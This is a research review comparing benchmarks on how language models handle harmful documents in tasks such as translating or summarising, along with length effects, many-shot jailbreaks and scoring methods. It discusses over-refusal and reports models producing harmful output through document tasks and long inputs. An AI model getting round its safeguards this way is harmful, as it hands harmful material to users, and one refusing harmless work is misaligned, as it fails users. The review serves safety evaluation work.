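Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write 100 questions in each of ten categories of harm. Two people removed questions that were unrealistic, hard to understand or almost identical to another, and kept 50 per category. The model then answered each question five times. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful, and these became the test documents.

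The texts average about 311 tokens, a fifth of the length of the attack-made documents. They also overlap, since they come from at most 500 questions, with nearly three texts per question on average. That is still much less repetition than in the attack-made set, which has 13 documents per request.

The subjects also differ. The ten categories come from the moderation service's list and cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Self-harm accounts for 580 texts, or 43% of the total. No category is devoted to crimes like tax fraud or identity theft, which are typical AdvBench subjects.

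Each target model received every text with each of nine instructions. The table shows how often the moderation service flagged the output as harmful, averaged over the nine target models.

| Task | What the model had to produce | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | The text in traditional Chinese | 51.2% |
| Summarising | A detailed summary in bullet points | 40.0% |
| Explaining | An explanation with examples | 35.2% |
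| Writing a story | A story based on the text | 32.5% |
| Polishing | A better-written version of the text | 31.9% |
| Extending | The text with additions | 26.8% |
| Advising on publicity | Ways to spread each point to the public | 14.5% |
| Imitating the style | Posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's tone | 9.5% |
| Reusing the topic | Posts about the same group on the text's topic | 7.1% |

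Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless because each instruction passes their check when read without the text. That seems reasonable for translation, but less so for extending a text or advising on publicity, because someone who asks for more of a text that encourages self-harm, or for ways to spread it, is asking for new harmful material.

The tasks that rely most on the user's text had some of the highest rates of harmful output, and those that rely most on the model's own knowledge had the lowest. Chu and colleagues conclude that a task becomes riskier the more it depends on what the user supplies. Polishing fits this pattern less well, because it returns the whole text, as translation does, but had a lower rate than summarising. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, produced harmful output for 95.6% of translations and only 41.6% of polished texts. Perhaps models tone down offensive wording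 when they polish a text, so that the moderation service no longer flags it.

### Differences between the models

The harmful response rate varied even more between models than between tasks. Averaged over the nine tasks, it ranged from 4.3% for Llama3 to 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other rates were 8.7% for Llama2, 11.8% for Gemma, 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, 35.5% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini-3-Pro, 43.2% for Vicuna and 43.8% for Qwen3. Newer models have since superseded all of these, including the study's most recent, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro.

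GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, and Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that updates do not necessarily make models safer with harmful documents. But about half of the increase in harmful responses came from the two violence categories, which contain only 15% of the texts. The moderation service defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which would also cover many novels and news reports. A model that became more willing to work with violent fiction would therefore score worse on this test.

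The increase is harder to excuse for texts that encourage self-harm or explain how to do it. On these, GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful responses on an average of 0.8 of the nine tasks and GPT-5.2 on 2.9. GPT-5.2 did somewhat better than GPT-4 Turbo on sexual content.

The low rates for the Llama models are also somewhat uncertain. Chu and colleagues report the average number of harmful responses per text, which should equal nine times the average rate. The two figures agree closely for most models, but the number per text gives a rate of about 2.0% instead of 4.3% for Llama3, and about 7.6% instead of 8.7% for Llama2. Using these lower rates would not change the order of the models.

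The main experiment also had no benign control documents. Chu and colleagues argue that over-refusal did not occur, since every text was a severe violation. If so, each refusal was appropriate, but the experiment does not show how Llama3 would treat a harmless text with the same instruction.

### Why translation changed places

Both studies used translation into Chinese, so the language does not explain why translation was the most refused task in one study and led to the most harmful output in the other. The studies also differed in their documents, document length, counting method and models, which might explain the difference.

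The way the documents were made is unlikely to explain the gap between how often models summarise them and how often they translate them. Fu and colleagues found that Llama2-7B's gap was wider on the BeaverTails texts, which involved no attack, than on any of the attack-made sets. The larger Llama2-13B summarised about 46% of the BeaverTails texts and translated about 16%. If something about attack-made documents made models refuse to translate them, the gap should have been narrower on BeaverTails.

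Chu and colleagues themselves tested whether the source of a text matters. They had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan, an anonymous internet forum, and compared the 184 rewrites that the moderation service still flagged with their originals. GPT-5.2 gave an average of 3.27 harmful responses out of nine to the human posts and 3.20 to the rewrites. Llama2 averaged 0.71 for both. Whether a human or a model wrote the wording therefore seems to make little difference when the content stays the same.

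The subject of a text matters much more, at least for Llama2. Llama2 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.3 of the nine tasks for texts with graphic violence, and on none for the 94 texts in the main hate category. Texts with graphic violence, sexual content or statements of intent to self-harm make up a third of the total but led to 86% of Llama2's harmful responses.

A set of criminal how-to guides could thus give quite different rates from a set of violent or sexual texts. But the ranking of the tasks would reverse only if the subject affected translation and summarising differently. This remains possible, because Chu and colleagues found some of the highest rates when models translated graphic violence.

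Length does not look like a promising explanation either. The attack-made documents are about five times as long as those of Chu and colleagues. But Fu and colleagues describe them as longer than the BeaverTails texts too, and translation was the most refused task on both the attack-made documents and the BeaverTails texts. Researchers have tested more directly how length affects refusals in general.

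The counting method matters more. Fu and colleagues counted responses that contained no refusal phrase, while Chu and colleagues counted harmful outputs. Suppose a model summarises 80 out of 100 harmful texts and translates 60 of them. If 40 of the summaries and 55 of the translations are harmful, the model refuses to translate more often than it refuses to summarise, but translation still has the higher rate of harmful responses. This could easily happen, because a summary can leave out the worst details that a faithful translation has to keep.

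Some replies also get opposite labels under the two methods. Chu and colleagues describe models that apologise for being unable to translate a text and then offer a politer version that is still harmful. This would be a refusal under the first method because of the apology, but a harmful response under the second because of the content.

But Llama2-7B summarised about three times as many Diverse-Topic documents as it translated. Even if every translation were harmful, translation would produce more harmful outputs only if fewer than about a third of the summaries were harmful. Fu and colleagues found that summaries and translations both scored high for harmfulness, so such a low share is unlikely for their documents.

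The listed refusal phrases are all in English, so a refusal in Chinese would have been counted as a processed document. That error would raise the rate for translation, so the list did not obviously make translation look worse than it was.

The choice of models probably explains much of the rest. Fu and colleagues left out models that almost never refused, such as Vicuna, while Chu and colleagues included a later version of Vicuna and several other permissive models. A model that rarely refuses will tend to produce the most harmful output on whichever task preserves the most of the document's harmful content, which is plausibly translation.

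Qwen3 gave harmful responses to 95.6% of translation requests, so it can have refused very few. Its rate for summarising was 74.0%, which may be lower because it refused more often, wrote milder summaries, or both. Gemini-3-Pro produced harmful output for 61.4% of translations.

Llama2-7B, the only model that both groups tested extensively, gave harmful responses far less often than Qwen3. Its harmful response rates for all nine tasks add up to about 78%, less than Qwen3's rate for translation alone. Llama2 therefore did not translate harmful texts freely in the newer study either.

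Llama2's rates also don't follow the average order of the tasks. Across the nine models, explaining a text produced harmful output more than twice as often as advising on publicity, but Llama2's rates for the two tasks were nearly equal, at 8.8% and 9.1%. Llama2, Llama3 and Gemma together produced at most a tenth of the harmful responses in the study, so the average order mostly reflects the six more permissive models.

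The two findings can therefore both be right. Llama2 seems unusually reluctant to translate harmful text into Chinese, and models that refuse less produce a lot of harmful text when they translate. A researcher could check this by giving both sets of documents to the same models and scoring each response for both refusal and harm.

### Web documents with harmful instructions

Lu and colleagues had 46 crowd-workers collect web pages for LongSafety by searching for keywords from a supplied list, such as "fraud" and "self-harm". Each document had to be in English and longer than 3,000 words. The workers could use encyclopedia entries, research papers or news articles, and could join several related pages together.

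For each document, the workers wrote three instructions they expected to cause a safety problem. The researchers kept the one most likely to succeed and removed cases where the instruction did not fit the document. This left 1,543 cases, which cover seven kinds of harm and six kinds of task: answering questions, generating text, brainstorming, summarising, rewriting and role-playing.

Lu and colleagues tested each case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A system of three language-model agents judged the responses, and a case counted as safe only if both were safe. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety rate of the 16 models, at 77.7%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 76.8%. The other 14 models were all below 55%. GPT-4o scored 40.4%, and a small model from Mistral scored lowest, at 12.3%. Developers have since replaced these models as well.

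These are poor results, but they do not measure how a model responds to a harmless task with a harmful text. For example, two of the documents are respectable, but the instructions that go with them are harmful. One reviews research on screening young people for depression, and its instruction asks how a student could make a classmate depressed. The other examines why women in Canadian psychiatry publish less than men early in their careers and calls for fairer opportunities. Its instruction asks for a summary of reasons to exclude women from academic research.

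A model with only task-level safety could get a perfect score by refusing every harmful instruction. LongSafety therefore mainly tests whether task-level safety persists when a long document is added.

Lu and colleagues also gave the models the instructions without the documents, and the results confirm that the instructions are harmful on their own. GPT-4o responded unsafely to 26.3% of the instructions. An instruction that only asks for a translation would be very unlikely to cause an unsafe response, because without the document there is nothing harmful to translate.

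Every model was safer without the document. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had a safety rate of 74.2% with the instruction alone and 13.4% with the document. The scoring rule exaggerates such drops somewhat, because a case with a document counts as safe only if both responses are safe. If the two responses were independent and each had a 74.2% chance of being safe, both would be safe 55% of the time. The rule could therefore account for about 19 points of the 61-point drop, leaving about 42.

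Safety rates also varied by task, averaging 46.3% for answering questions but below 30% for summarising, rewriting, brainstorming and generating text. The low rate for summarising is only weak support for the finding that models are careless with summaries. A model that agrees to summarise the reasons for excluding women from research has to build a harmful argument, which is a different task from summarising a harmful text.

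### A multiple-choice test

Huang, Liu and colleagues built another test for long documents, LongSafetyBench. It comes from a separate paper also called *LongSafety* (2024, later revised), named after the training dataset they released with it. The test has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks, and the average length is 41,900 tokens.

Some test items pair a harmless document with a misleading question, as Lu and colleagues did. Others hide harmful passages in a longer text or use material that is harmful throughout. For some of this last type, the researchers used crime fiction, which can describe a murder in detail without being harmful in the way a poisoning guide is. Even these items therefore differ from the tests that use texts produced by adversarial attacks.

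Each question typically has four possible answers. One shows that the model misunderstood the task, another that it missed the relevant information, a third that it recognised the danger but responded unsafely, and the last that it recognised the danger and responded safely. The test gives two scores: how often the model picks either of the last two answers, and how often it picks the safe one.

Huang, Liu and colleagues report both scores for six small open models before any extra safety training. The models picked an answer that recognised the danger 56% to 73% of the time, and the safe answer 37% to 51% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% and 25%, so the first score is weaker than it looks. The gap still suggests models can notice harmful material and respond badly to it.

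Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they cannot show what a model would write. A model might pick the safe answer from a list and then produce a full translation when a user asks for one. The researchers acknowledge that this format limits what they can learn about open-ended responses.

### The four tests compared

Only the first two tests in the table consistently give a model a harmful text to work on, and they measure different things.

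| Test | Source of documents | Size | Average length | Tasks | Scoring | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Attacks on two safety-trained models | 6,985 documents | 1,520 tokens | Seven language tasks, plus the document alone | Share of responses without a refusal phrase | Llama2 refused translation most and summarising least |
| Chu and colleagues | An uncensored model | 1,357 texts | About 311 tokens | Nine writing tasks | Share of outputs that a moderation service flagged | Translation led to the most harmful output |
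| Lu and colleagues | Web pages on sensitive subjects | 1,543 cases | 5,424 words | Six kinds of task with harmful instructions | Share of cases with two safe responses | 14 of 16 models had safety rates below 55% |
| Huang, Liu and colleagues | Retrieved documents and dialogues, some with harmful passages added | About 1,000 questions | 41,900 tokens | Ten multiple-choice tasks | Shares of answers that recognise danger and that are safe | Models recognised danger more often than they chose the safe answer |

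## Does the length of a document weaken a model's refusals?

The four tests used documents of very different lengths, but the tests also differed in so many other ways that we can learn little about length by comparing their results. Several researchers have instead varied the length within a single test. Their results suggest that extra length alone has little effect on most models, but it seems to weaken refusals in some Llama models.

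The effect of length is hard to isolate because other things usually change with it. Suppose someone expands a 500-word guide to tax fraud into a 5,000-word document. If the new text is more advice on fraud, the document contains ten times as much harmful material. If it is an ordinary introduction to tax law, the amount of harmful material stays the same, but its share of the document falls to 10%. If it is about gardening, the share falls just as far, and most of the document is also unrelated to tax. A model might react to any of these changes.

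### Comparing long texts with short ones

Fu and colleagues took three sets of harmful answers from BeaverTails: the 1,000 longest, the 1,000 shortest and a random 1,000. The longest texts had the highest process rate on every task except restoring capitals and predicting the next sentence.

The researchers had expected this because they believed safety training used mostly short prompts. They suggest the two exceptions are tasks that usefulness training rarely includes, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

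The experiment can't isolate the effect of length because the three samples contain different texts. A short harmful answer might be a one-line insult, while a long one is more likely to give instructions or background. Llama2 is also much more cautious about some subjects than others.

Fu and colleagues describe their attack-made documents as both longer and more harmful than the BeaverTails texts. In their main results, Llama2-7B processed a smaller share of the full attack-made set than of the BeaverTails texts in seven of the eight conditions, and an equal share when translating. If length were the main influence, the model should have processed a larger share of the attack-made documents, so the results show how much content can matter.

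### Lengthening a document on the same subject

Lu and colleagues varied document length while keeping the subject and the instruction the same. They took 200 LongSafety cases with documents of over 8,000 words and cut each document into 100-word paragraphs. GPT-4o mini scored each paragraph for its relevance to the case's safety keyword, such as "fraud". The researchers then rebuilt each document at several lengths from its highest-scoring paragraphs.

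The safety rates of the Llama 3.1 models fell steadily as the documents got longer. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rate fell sharply between no document and 500 words, then changed little, even with thousands more words. A small amount of closely related text apparently caused most of their drop in safety.

The scoring may exaggerate that first drop if Lu and colleagues used LongSafety's usual rule, which requires two safe responses with a document but only one without. The rule can't explain the steady decline of the Llama 3.1 models, though, because it would apply equally at every length above zero.

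This experiment doesn't fully isolate length either. Since the most relevant paragraphs go in first, each extension adds relevant material but lowers the average relevance. The Llama 3.1 models could have reacted to the length or to the growing amount of relevant text. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about seven percentage points for a rate near 50%, so a modest effect on GPT-4o could have gone unnoticed.

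### Changing the relevance but not the length

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave models 400 instructions in four settings:

- with no document
- with random words
- with a document from a case about a different kind of harm
- with the original document.

For each instruction, the random words and the two documents were the same length. All four models, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, were least safe with the original document. Random words and unrelated documents gave similar results, even though the unrelated documents were also about sensitive subjects, such as self-harm when the instruction was about fraud.

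Relevance made less difference to the Llama 3.1 models than to the GPT-4o models. This fits the previous experiment, in which the GPT-4o models reacted mainly to the first 500 words.

A relevant document could make a model less safe in at least two ways. It might supply details that the model would not have produced by itself, or it might make a harmful request look like an ordinary request to work with a source. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

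It is also unclear how far the finding applies to harmless instructions. LongSafety's instructions are harmful by themselves, so a tester can replace the document and still have a harmful request. When the request is to translate a guide to tax fraud, the harm is in the guide, so the tester has to keep it and can vary only the relevance of the harmless text around it.

### Repeating the same passage

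Chu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of length. They cut each of their 94 hateful texts to about 100 tokens, then made longer inputs by repeating the text, so that eight copies came to about 800 tokens. The meaning stayed almost the same, and the whole input was harmful at every length. Six models translated these inputs, and people judged whether the output was harmful.

For Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, the harmful response rate fell slightly as the input grew. The researchers read the responses and found that the models were not refusing more often. The repetition confused some of them, and their responses included requests that the user stop repeating the text.

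The lack of an increase is better evidence about Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo, which were more cautious to begin with, than about GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already produced harmful output for all the original hateful texts, so it had almost no room to get worse. Vicuna also rarely refuses.

The harmful response rate rose by up to 0.078 on Llama2 (about 7 of the 94 texts) and 0.211 on Llama3 (about 20). Because these are the largest increases at any length tested, the small rise on Llama2 is less convincing, though the rise on Llama3 is harder to attribute to chance. Both models showed a similar but much weaker trend when asked to write new posts on the text's topic.

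The increases appeared only when the input was close to the longest that Chu and colleagues allowed. They limited the input to half of what each model can handle, about 2,000 tokens for Llama2 and 4,000 for Llama3, to leave room for the translation. The cause may therefore be how close the text comes to a model's limit, and a model that can handle far more text might show no effect at the same length.

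The documents that Fu and colleagues produced with adversarial attacks average 1,520 tokens, which is not far below Llama2's limit. Their length could have made Llama2 slightly more likely to translate them, but the model still refused about 90% of the Diverse-Topic set.

### The share of harmful text

Chu and colleagues also found that mixing harmless text into a harmful document can make some models less likely to refuse it. Two studies of how well models detect harmful text suggest a reason.

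Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. The lists ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens in the main experiments. The models found fewer of the harmful sentences when the researchers added harmless ones without changing the number of harmful ones. The models also missed more harmful sentences in longer lists.

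However, the models estimated the share of harmful sentences fairly well, even when they misidentified which ones were harmful. That may be enough for a refusal, since a model can decline to translate a document without locating every harmful sentence. The lists were also random collections of sentences, mostly from social media, and harmful sections might be easier or harder to spot in a coherent document.

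In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) more directly separated the effect of length from the effect of the share of harmful text. They tested 15 safety filters, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe, often to screen another model's inputs or outputs. In one set of documents, they surrounded each harmful text with harmless Wikipedia passages, and in the other they repeated the harmful text to reach the same length, much as Chu and colleagues did.

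As the inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the filters' average detection rate fell from 76% to 25% with the Wikipedia passages, and from 85% to 68% with repetition. Length alone therefore lowered the rate by about 18 percentage points, while length and dilution together lowered it by about 51. With the Wikipedia passages, one filter's detection rate fell by only 15 points, while another's fell by 86.

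Filters are a useful comparison for chat models, but a filter only has to label the text. A chat model also has an instruction to follow, and it may do so even after detecting the harm.

### Longer inputs and newer models

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 study of safety-sensitive documents. In a control condition, the team placed one of 100 AdvBench requests openly in a text and counted a response as safe unless it fully carried out the request.

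The average safety rate was 100% with no added text, 96% in a context of 16,000 tokens taken mostly from books, and 95% at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models stayed at 100%. Gemini-3-flash fell to 55% and accounts for more than half of the average decline. This is good evidence that most of these models still avoid carrying out an obvious harmful request in a very long input, even though the added text both lengthened the input and diluted the request.

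But not every safe response was a refusal. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, identified 95% of them with no added text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Some models may therefore have seemed safe because they overlooked the harmful request. The study also tested single blunt requests, which differ from a harmful guide that the user wants summarised.

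Adding length can raise a model's refusal rate as well as lower it. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, by adding up to 200,000 tokens of text to harmful tasks. With random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, though the paper gives the final rate as about 10% in one place and half the original in another.

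These changes in refusal rate are an imperfect measure of safety. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it was completing more harmful tasks. The researchers also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

In very long inputs, the number of tokens may matter more than their content. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that the success rate of one type of jailbreak depended more on total length than on the number of examples. Long hostile conversations are a separate problem. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety declined as these conversations continued, but did not show that the accumulated text was the only cause.

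### Separating the causes

The evidence best supports relevance as the cause of weaker refusals in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only when the instruction is itself harmful. For Llama3, it best supports length as the cause, near the limit of what the model can handle. Length may also explain the decline of the Llama 3.1 models, although they received more relevant material as the documents grew. The share of harmful text clearly affects how well filters and small models detect it, but there is less evidence about its effect on refusals. For most of the newest models tested, neither length nor dilution had much effect when the harmful request was obvious.

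One experiment could compare the causes by using four versions of each harmful document. The table uses a 500-word guide to tax fraud as an example.

| Version | Total length | Share from the fraud guide | Rest of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 words | 100% | None |
| Repeated | 4,000 words | 100% | None |
| Same subject | 4,000 words | 12.5% | Harmless text about tax |
| Other subject | 4,000 words | 12.5% | Harmless text about gardening |

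Comparing the short version with the repeated version would show the effect of length. Comparing the repeated version with the same-subject version would show the effect of how much of the document is harmful, and comparing the last two versions would show whether the relevance of the surrounding text matters. Each model would get the same instruction every time, in a new conversation.

Repetition is an imperfect way to lengthen a document because it can confuse a model. A 4,000-word guide to tax fraud without repetition would read more naturally, but it would also contain more harmful information. No experiment can vary length while holding both the amount and the share of harmful text constant, because the amount equals the length multiplied by the share. Testing long documents with and without repetition would show whether the result depends on it.

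The experiment would also need benign control documents of the same lengths, with a guide to filing an honest tax return in place of the fraud guide. If a model also refused or garbled the long harmless versions, then length had affected more than the model's safety. With 400 guides, the margin of error for the difference between two refusal rates near 30% would be about six points, and probably less because every guide appears in every version. People should score at least some of the responses, since filters that miss harmful passages in long inputs may also miss them in long translations.

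## How are responses scored, and how far can the scores be trusted?

A refusal rate or harmful response rate is only as reliable as the method used to classify the responses. Researchers have used phrase lists, toxicity scores, moderation classifiers, language models and human reviewers. All of these make mistakes, including some that are specific to summaries, translations and other tasks involving a long text.

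### Refusal phrases

The method that takes the least computation is to search each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count it as a refusal if it contains any of them. Fu and colleagues took this method from Zou and colleagues, who used it to check whether their attacks had worked. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) also used it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* and printed their list of 29 phrases.

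Some of the entries are single words, including "illegal", "unethical" and "OpenAI". This is reasonable for short harmful questions, because a model that calls something illegal is usually explaining why it won't help. But when the model is working on a document, the word may come from the document itself. A faithful summary of a guide to tax fraud could easily mention that the scheme is illegal, and the method would then record a refusal. This error is even more likely when the task is to restore capitals, because a perfect response repeats every word of the document.

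The list also misses some refusals. "I won't translate this" and "I can't help with that" contain none of the 29 phrases, so both would count as processed documents.

If Fu and colleagues used the same list, these errors probably made the gap between summarising and translating look smaller than it was, because accidental matches lower the rate for summaries but rarely affect translations into Chinese. It is less certain where restoring capitals ranks among the tasks, since its true rate could be much higher than recorded.

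A phrase list also fails when a reply refuses and then complies, as in the more polite but still harmful translations mentioned earlier. Chu and colleagues suspect that such replies come from training data in which people preferred an alternative answer to a bare refusal.

Even without such errors, a task process rate doesn't measure how much harmful text the model produced, because a harmless one-word sentiment label counts as much as a full translation.

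### Toxicity scores

Toxicity classifiers such as Detoxify score how offensive a text is, so they work better on insults than on harmful instructions. Their scores can also mislead when a response quotes its source, since a fair summary of a court case about racist abuse could get a high score for repeating the abuse.

Chu and colleagues tested Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective, on 600 responses that two people had labelled as harmful or harmless. Its accuracy was below 0.73, which is poor because most responses in the study were harmless. The moderation service they used for their main results flagged only about 28% of all responses. If the human labels for the sample had a similar balance, a program that called every response harmless would have scored about 0.72.

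### Moderation classifiers

Moderation classifiers detect specific kinds of prohibited content, such as encouragement of self-harm. On the same 600 responses, the first version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, also scored below 0.73. Llama Guard 2 and 3 scored about 0.80, and OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with the human labels 81% of the time. With 600 responses, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the test doesn't show that it is more accurate than the newer versions of Llama Guard. Chu and colleagues chose the Moderation API partly because it is fast and uses the same categories as their documents.

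A classifier with an accuracy of 0.81 can produce large errors in the harmful response rate. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are harmful and the classifier mislabels 19. The measured rate would be 21% if all 19 were missed harmful responses, or 59% if all were false alarms. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, but Chu and colleagues report only the overall accuracy. They also don't report accuracy for each task, although translation is the only task that asks for output in Chinese. If the classifier is less accurate in Chinese, the true rate for translation could be higher than the reported 51.2%.

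The Moderation API also selected the documents. Two people checked 400 of the selected texts and agreed, after discussion, that all of them were harmful, which is good evidence that the selected documents belong in the test. But nobody reports checking the 1,143 texts that the API did not flag, which may include kinds of harm it tends to miss. The selection could also affect comparisons between tasks, because the API is likely to flag a response that closely repeats a document it has already flagged.

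Longer texts make classifiers less reliable. When Chu and colleagues varied the length of the harmful text and its share of the input, they found that the Moderation API and Llama Guard were no longer accurate enough to score the responses, so they had people score them instead.

Fu and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether the model had done the task. They treated harmful output as indirect evidence that it had, because a real summary of a harmful document should contain some of the harm. This works reasonably well for summaries and translations, but not for sentiment labels, since a correct label and an irrelevant reply would both score low. For sentiment labels, they had to rely on reading examples.

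### Language model judges

A language model judging responses can follow written rules and take the source document into account. Lu and colleagues give the example of a response that repeats the source's examples of cyberattacks to explain the defences against them. The response is safe by their standard, but a judge that has not understood the source may label it unsafe.

Their judge for LongSafety divides the work between three copies of GPT-4o mini:

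1. The Risk Analyzer receives only the instruction. It identifies the danger and describes what a safe response and an unsafe one might look like.
2. The Context Summarizer receives the document and the instruction, and writes a short summary of the parts that bear on the instruction.
3. The Safety Judge receives both of these analyses, the instruction and the response, and labels the response safe or unsafe. It never receives the full document.

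Lu and colleagues tested this judge on 500 cases that humans had labeled, half as safe and half as unsafe. It scored 0.920, compared with 0.836 for GPT-4o alone and 0.860 for GPT-4o mini alone.

The published scores for safe and unsafe cases imply that GPT-4o called 60 of the 250 safe responses unsafe and 22 of the 250 unsafe responses safe. The three-part judge reduced these errors to 28 and 12. Both judges were too strict more often than too lenient, which is consistent with the cyberattack example.

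An overly strict judge lowers scores more in LongSafety than in most tests, because a case counts as safe only if both of its responses are judged safe. If the judge wrongly rejected 28 in 250 safe responses throughout the benchmark, and its errors were independent, a model that always responded safely would score about 79%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 77.7%. However, the judge must wrongly reject a smaller share of plain refusals, because GPT-4o scored 95.2% when Lu and colleagues added a prompt telling it to put safety first. Most of the judge's false alarms are probably on responses that use the document.

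The judge's accuracy may not carry over to tests with harmless instructions. Without the Context Summarizer, its accuracy was still 0.896. Adding the Risk Analyzer to GPT-4o mini corrected a net 18 cases, and adding the Context Summarizer corrected another 12. The larger gain came from the Risk Analyzer, which reads only the instruction. It has plenty to analyse in a question about how to launder money, but very little in a request to translate a text.

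GPT-4o mini was also one of the models under test, which leaves open whether it judged its own responses more leniently.

By contrast, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave their judge only the response, so that the instructions could not influence the label. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted replies to short requests into six categories, including compliance, refusal and "safe help" (declining the harmful part of a request and offering a useful alternative).

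Three versions of the judging instructions produced the same label for 75.1% of about 2.5 million responses. The automated judge's labels matched those of one human rater less often, on 72 of 105 responses. They matched on 35 of the 38 responses that the rater labelled compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater labelled safe help.

Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements between the judge and the rater and found that the rater was sometimes at fault, having applied "safe help" to replies that simply gave information, with no visible refusal or limit. Document tests are likely to produce many responses that are similarly hard to classify, such as a summary of a poisoning guide that leaves out the doses.

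### Human labels

All of these accuracy figures treat human labels as correct. Two people labelled the 600 responses for Chu and colleagues, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They sometimes disagreed because one of them didn't know an obscure slur, or because they differed on how severe a sexual description was. For fewer than 1% of responses, the label depended on context, such as a remark telling someone to go back to a particular region, and they labelled these harmless.

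For LongSafety's 500 cases, three crowd-workers gave consistent labels about 82% of the time, and the researchers reviewed the rest. The lower figure may be due to the much longer documents, since a person comparing a response with 5,000 words of source text can easily miss the sentence that makes the response harmful or excuses it.

Human labelling is also slow. Annotation took Chu and colleagues more than 300 person-hours, but the 600 labelled responses are about 0.5% of the 109,917 in their main experiment. In practice, researchers use human labels to check an automatic judge and then rely on the judge.

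| Judge | Human-labelled test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 600 responses to nine document tasks | Under 0.73 |
| Llama Guard, first version | 600 responses to nine document tasks | Under 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 2 and 3 | 600 responses to nine document tasks | About 0.80 |
| Moderation API | 600 responses to nine document tasks | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 500 LongSafety cases | 0.836 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 500 LongSafety cases | 0.838 |
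| GPT-4o mini | 500 LongSafety cases | 0.860 |
| Three-part judge | 500 LongSafety cases | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, six categories | 105 replies, mostly to short requests | 0.686 |

Figures from different test sets are not directly comparable. Random guessing would score 0.50 on the LongSafety cases, while labeling every response harmless would probably score over 0.70 on the set of 600 responses. Sorting replies into six categories is harder than either of these tasks.

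### Why a refusal rate is ambiguous

Even if the judge scores every response correctly, the refusal rate doesn't show why a model refused. A model that refuses to translate 90% of harmful documents may be good at recognising them, or it may refuse most translations of any kind.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates these possibilities. It needs two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful items that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless items that it refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth use them to calculate two measures:

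d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.50 into 0, 0.90 into 1.28 and 0.10 into −1.28.

The theory assumes that the model assigns every item a level of apparent harm and refuses when this level passes a threshold. Harmful items tend to have higher levels than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two groups. A d′ of zero means the model refuses harmful and harmless items equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. A negative c means the model is biased towards refusing.

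Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful documents and 100 harmless ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents refused | 90 | 98 |
| Harmless documents refused | 10 | 50 |
| Discriminability, d′ | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −1.03 |

Model B is worse than Model A at telling harmful documents from harmless ones, but a test with only harmful documents would rank it as safer. It refuses more of the harmful documents because it is stricter, and it also refuses half of the harmless ones. If Model A became strict enough to refuse 98 harmful documents, with its discriminability unchanged, it would refuse only about 31 harmless ones.

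The same ambiguity affects the main finding about Llama2-7B, which refused to translate 89.9% of the Diverse-Topic documents and to summarise 68.4%. Fu and colleagues interpret the difference as weaker safety alignment in summarising. But if the model also refused to translate 10% of comparable harmless documents and to summarise 2% of them, its d′ would be about 2.6 for both tasks. It would then be equally good at recognising harmful documents in either task, but more inclined to refuse translations. The false alarm rates are unknown without benign control documents, so nobody can tell whether this is the case.

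### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures to study system prompts, which are instructions a developer places before the user's request. They wrote prompts for eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail each. They then gave thirteen models the same harmful and harmless requests under each prompt. The requests were short, so the results may not hold for documents.

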